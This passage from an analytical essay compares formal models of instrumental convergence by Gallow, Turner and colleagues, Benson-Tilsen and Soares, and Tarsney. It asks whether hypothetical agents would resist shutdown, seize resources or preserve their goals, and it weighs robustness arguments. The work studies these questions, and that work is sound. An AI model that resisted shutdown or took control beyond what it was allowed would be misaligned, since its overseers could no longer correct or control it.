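Gallow starts with a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes we know nothing about what she wants. Each possible world gets a random number for how much she desires it. These numbers all have the same expected value, are distributed symmetrically around it, and are independent of each other. Gallow then asks which choices Sia would probably make.

In any single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to choose either, because every set of desires that makes seizing resources better than leaving them alone has a mirror image that makes it worse. With three or more acts, she leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance, if the random values follow a bell curve. In one illustration with three acts, her chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

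When Sia makes a series of decisions, she is also more likely to choose a path that gives her more choices later. In the shutdown example, she compares the value of shutdown with the value of A or B, whichever is higher, so she stays on two-thirds of the time. Gallow's model and the count of reward functions give the same result for this decision.

Gallow denies that a preference for more choices amounts to seeking power or survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of Russian roulette, so she will probably play. Eliminating humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents create situations in which she has to make decisions.

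Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards preserving her own desires, because a future Sia with different desires might choose badly by her present standards. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The word "promote" may also need a definition. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two accounts of what it means to promote a goal and finds that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

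### Which clause changes the answer?

The three models differ in several ways at once:

| | What power means | Goals considered | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Resources that make more actions possible | Any goal that depends little enough on the region | Every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if they are useful enough elsewhere | No estimate of how many goals qualify |
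| Turner and colleagues | The average value an optimal agent can achieve across many goals | All reassignments of rewards to states, counted equally | Where the symmetry holds, most reward functions favour keeping options open | The count depends on how the model divides up states |
| Gallow | No single definition, since the model tests choices directly | Random, independent desires for each world | Biases towards certainty, later choices and unchanged desires, but not towards resources as such | An outcome reached in two ways counts as two unrelated worlds |

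Comparing whole papers doesn't show which difference matters, so we need to hold one decision fixed and change one clause at a time. Suppose an agent can either work with the resources it has, which lets it bring about outcome A or B, or first take control of more resources, which lets it bring about A, B or C. The values of the outcomes are independent random draws from the same bell curve.

| Assumption | Prefers to take control | Prefers not to | Indifferent |
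|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cares only about the outcome, and taking control is free | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| The same, but taking control has a very small cost | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| An outcome reached by taking control is unrelated in value to the same outcome reached without it | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| The agent cares only about the outcome, taking control is free, and chance picks among the available outcomes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

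In the first line, taking control never hurts, and it helps whenever C is the best outcome. This is close to the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, where extra resources do no harm. Adding a tiny penalty for taking control reverses the majority, because the agent then takes control only if it wants C. The proportions are the same in the detour that Turner and colleagues describe, where one-third of reward functions favour the state with more POWER and two-thirds favour the other.

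The third line follows Gallow, who calls a decision *grand-world* when the description of each outcome includes the choice that led to it. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. There are then five possible worlds, three of which involve taking control. Gallow notes that both earlier papers instead assume a *small-world* decision, in which the same outcome can follow from different choices.

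Gallow's clause seems right to let the agent care about its methods, but it goes too far in treating the two versions of A as unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips would presumably value a million of them about equally however it got them. If it had only a slight preference about taking control, equally likely to be for or against, it would take control two-thirds of the time, because it would do so whenever C was best and half the time otherwise.

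The fourth line shows that having more possible outcomes is no advantage when the outcome depends on chance rather than the agent's choice.

The number of outcomes also matters. On the grand-world assumption, an agent that could choose among 100 outcomes after taking control, and only 10 otherwise, would take control 91% of the time. If it could choose among 10 outcomes after taking control and 12 otherwise, it would do so 45% of the time. So even the assumption behind Gallow's scepticism implies a strong tendency to seek power if power greatly increases what the agent can choose.

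Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar position with a more general model. The agent makes choices along a branching tree, and its goals are drawn at random without initially favouring any outcome. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no measure of power that makes this claim true can rank every pair of options.

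We can't say whether most agents would prefer shutdown to a coin toss between A and B without knowing something about their goals. If shutdown, A and B are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, shutdown is better in four of the six possible orders. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, the coin toss is better in four.

Tarsney argues that the theory predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as one with fewer options, whatever its goals. This is a reason to worry more about very capable systems, but the argument depends on the small-world assumption that the agent loses nothing by gaining such power.

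### When several models agree

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested a way to learn from models known to be false. If several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. The philosopher William Wimsatt developed this into a general account of robustness, in which agreement between methods matters to the extent that the methods are independent.

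Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if every model is false, or nobody knows whether one is true, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever follows from all of them must be true. Without that knowledge, the models may agree because they share a false assumption.

If ten models each have a 30% chance of being misleading and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead us is about six in a million. If the only possible error is an assumption they all share, that chance stays at 30%, however many more models with the same assumption we add.

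The models of power-seeking all assume that the agent has settled preferences and acts to satisfy them as well as it can, and they assume almost nothing about the people who design and train it. Thorstad considers this neutrality about designers a serious weakness, because we want to know what AI systems will do after people have tried to make them safe. If training led 95% of systems to value obeying a shutdown command above everything else, at most 5% would resist, even if almost all possible goals favoured resistance.

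Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but reply that good rewards may be hard to specify. This is reasonable, but we can't tell whether it is correct by counting possible goals.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis is better for making discoveries than for confirming them. Power-seeking is a good example. The models' agreement about the shutdown example is weak evidence about real AI systems. But comparing the models shows that the result depends on whether the agent can choose among later outcomes, and somebody could investigate that in a real system.

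### Who chooses the variants?

The choice of which definitions to include can still bias a map. A researcher who reports all the results for 100 definitions can have chosen those definitions to favour a conclusion, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose ten researchers each write a definition of power, and a theorem holds under five of them. An AI system then produces 90 small variations on one of those five, and the theorem holds under all of them too. The theorem now holds under 95% of the definitions in the table, though nobody has learned anything new. The Dreamland problem arises in the same way, because dividing one state into many changes what "most reward functions" favour. The share of definitions that support a conclusion therefore means little unless people can justify how they counted the definitions.

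An AI system that had learned to prefer easy proofs would make this worse, because the variants it proposed might all share the feature that makes the theorem easy to prove. Even a complete log of its search would contain a biased set of definitions.

The choice of which conclusions to test also matters. Mark Waser has argued that cooperation and trade are useful for most goals too. A table with rows only for resisting shutdown and seizing resources could make agents look dangerous just because nobody had checked whether the same definitions also led them to cooperate.

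### What an open entry means

Unsettled entries can also mislead. Suppose a conclusion is true under each of 20 definitions. Ten describe an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, and ten describe a more realistic agent that can make mistakes. If the proofs are easier for the idealized agent, the prover might find nine of those and only one of the others. The conclusion would then appear to depend on the idealization, when only the difficulty of proving it does.

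An entry in the map would also be left open if the conclusion were false for realistic agents but the counterexamples were too complicated for the prover to find. A reader may therefore assume whichever answer they already expected.

Researchers could measure the problem by adding statements they already know to be true or false. If the prover settles 18 of 20 such statements under the idealized definitions and only 2 of 20 under the realistic ones, an open entry for a realistic agent is very weak evidence of anything. This works only if the added statements are about as hard as the open ones, which is difficult to judge in advance.

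### Narrowing a disagreement to one clause

The best defence of the map is that people who disagree could build it together. Someone who thinks most goals lead to power-seeking would write some of the definitions, and a sceptic would write others. Each side would choose the cases it considered most realistic before anyone looked for proofs. Both sides could still overlook the same problem, but a bias that favoured one side would be much harder to hide. They would publish the whole table, including the open entries, as the reporting rules described earlier require.

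They could then look for pairs of definitions that differ in one clause and lead to different conclusions. The decision about outcomes A, B and C is an example. If the definition includes a tiny penalty, most agents prefer not to take control, and if it doesn't, none do. People on both sides could accept every number in that table, because each follows from its assumptions. They would still disagree about which row best describes an AI agent, but that question is much narrower than whether AI systems will seek power.

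Some disagreements won't narrow this far, because clauses can interact. For example, a small penalty matters a lot when the agent is otherwise indifferent about taking control, but hardly at all when it already has a strong preference. A clause's effect may also depend on several others. A map could reveal such interactions, which people comparing two published papers would easily miss.

No proof can show whether a trained AI system has preferences about how it reaches an outcome. To find out, researchers would have to study what these systems do when they could complete a task equally well with or without taking control of something.
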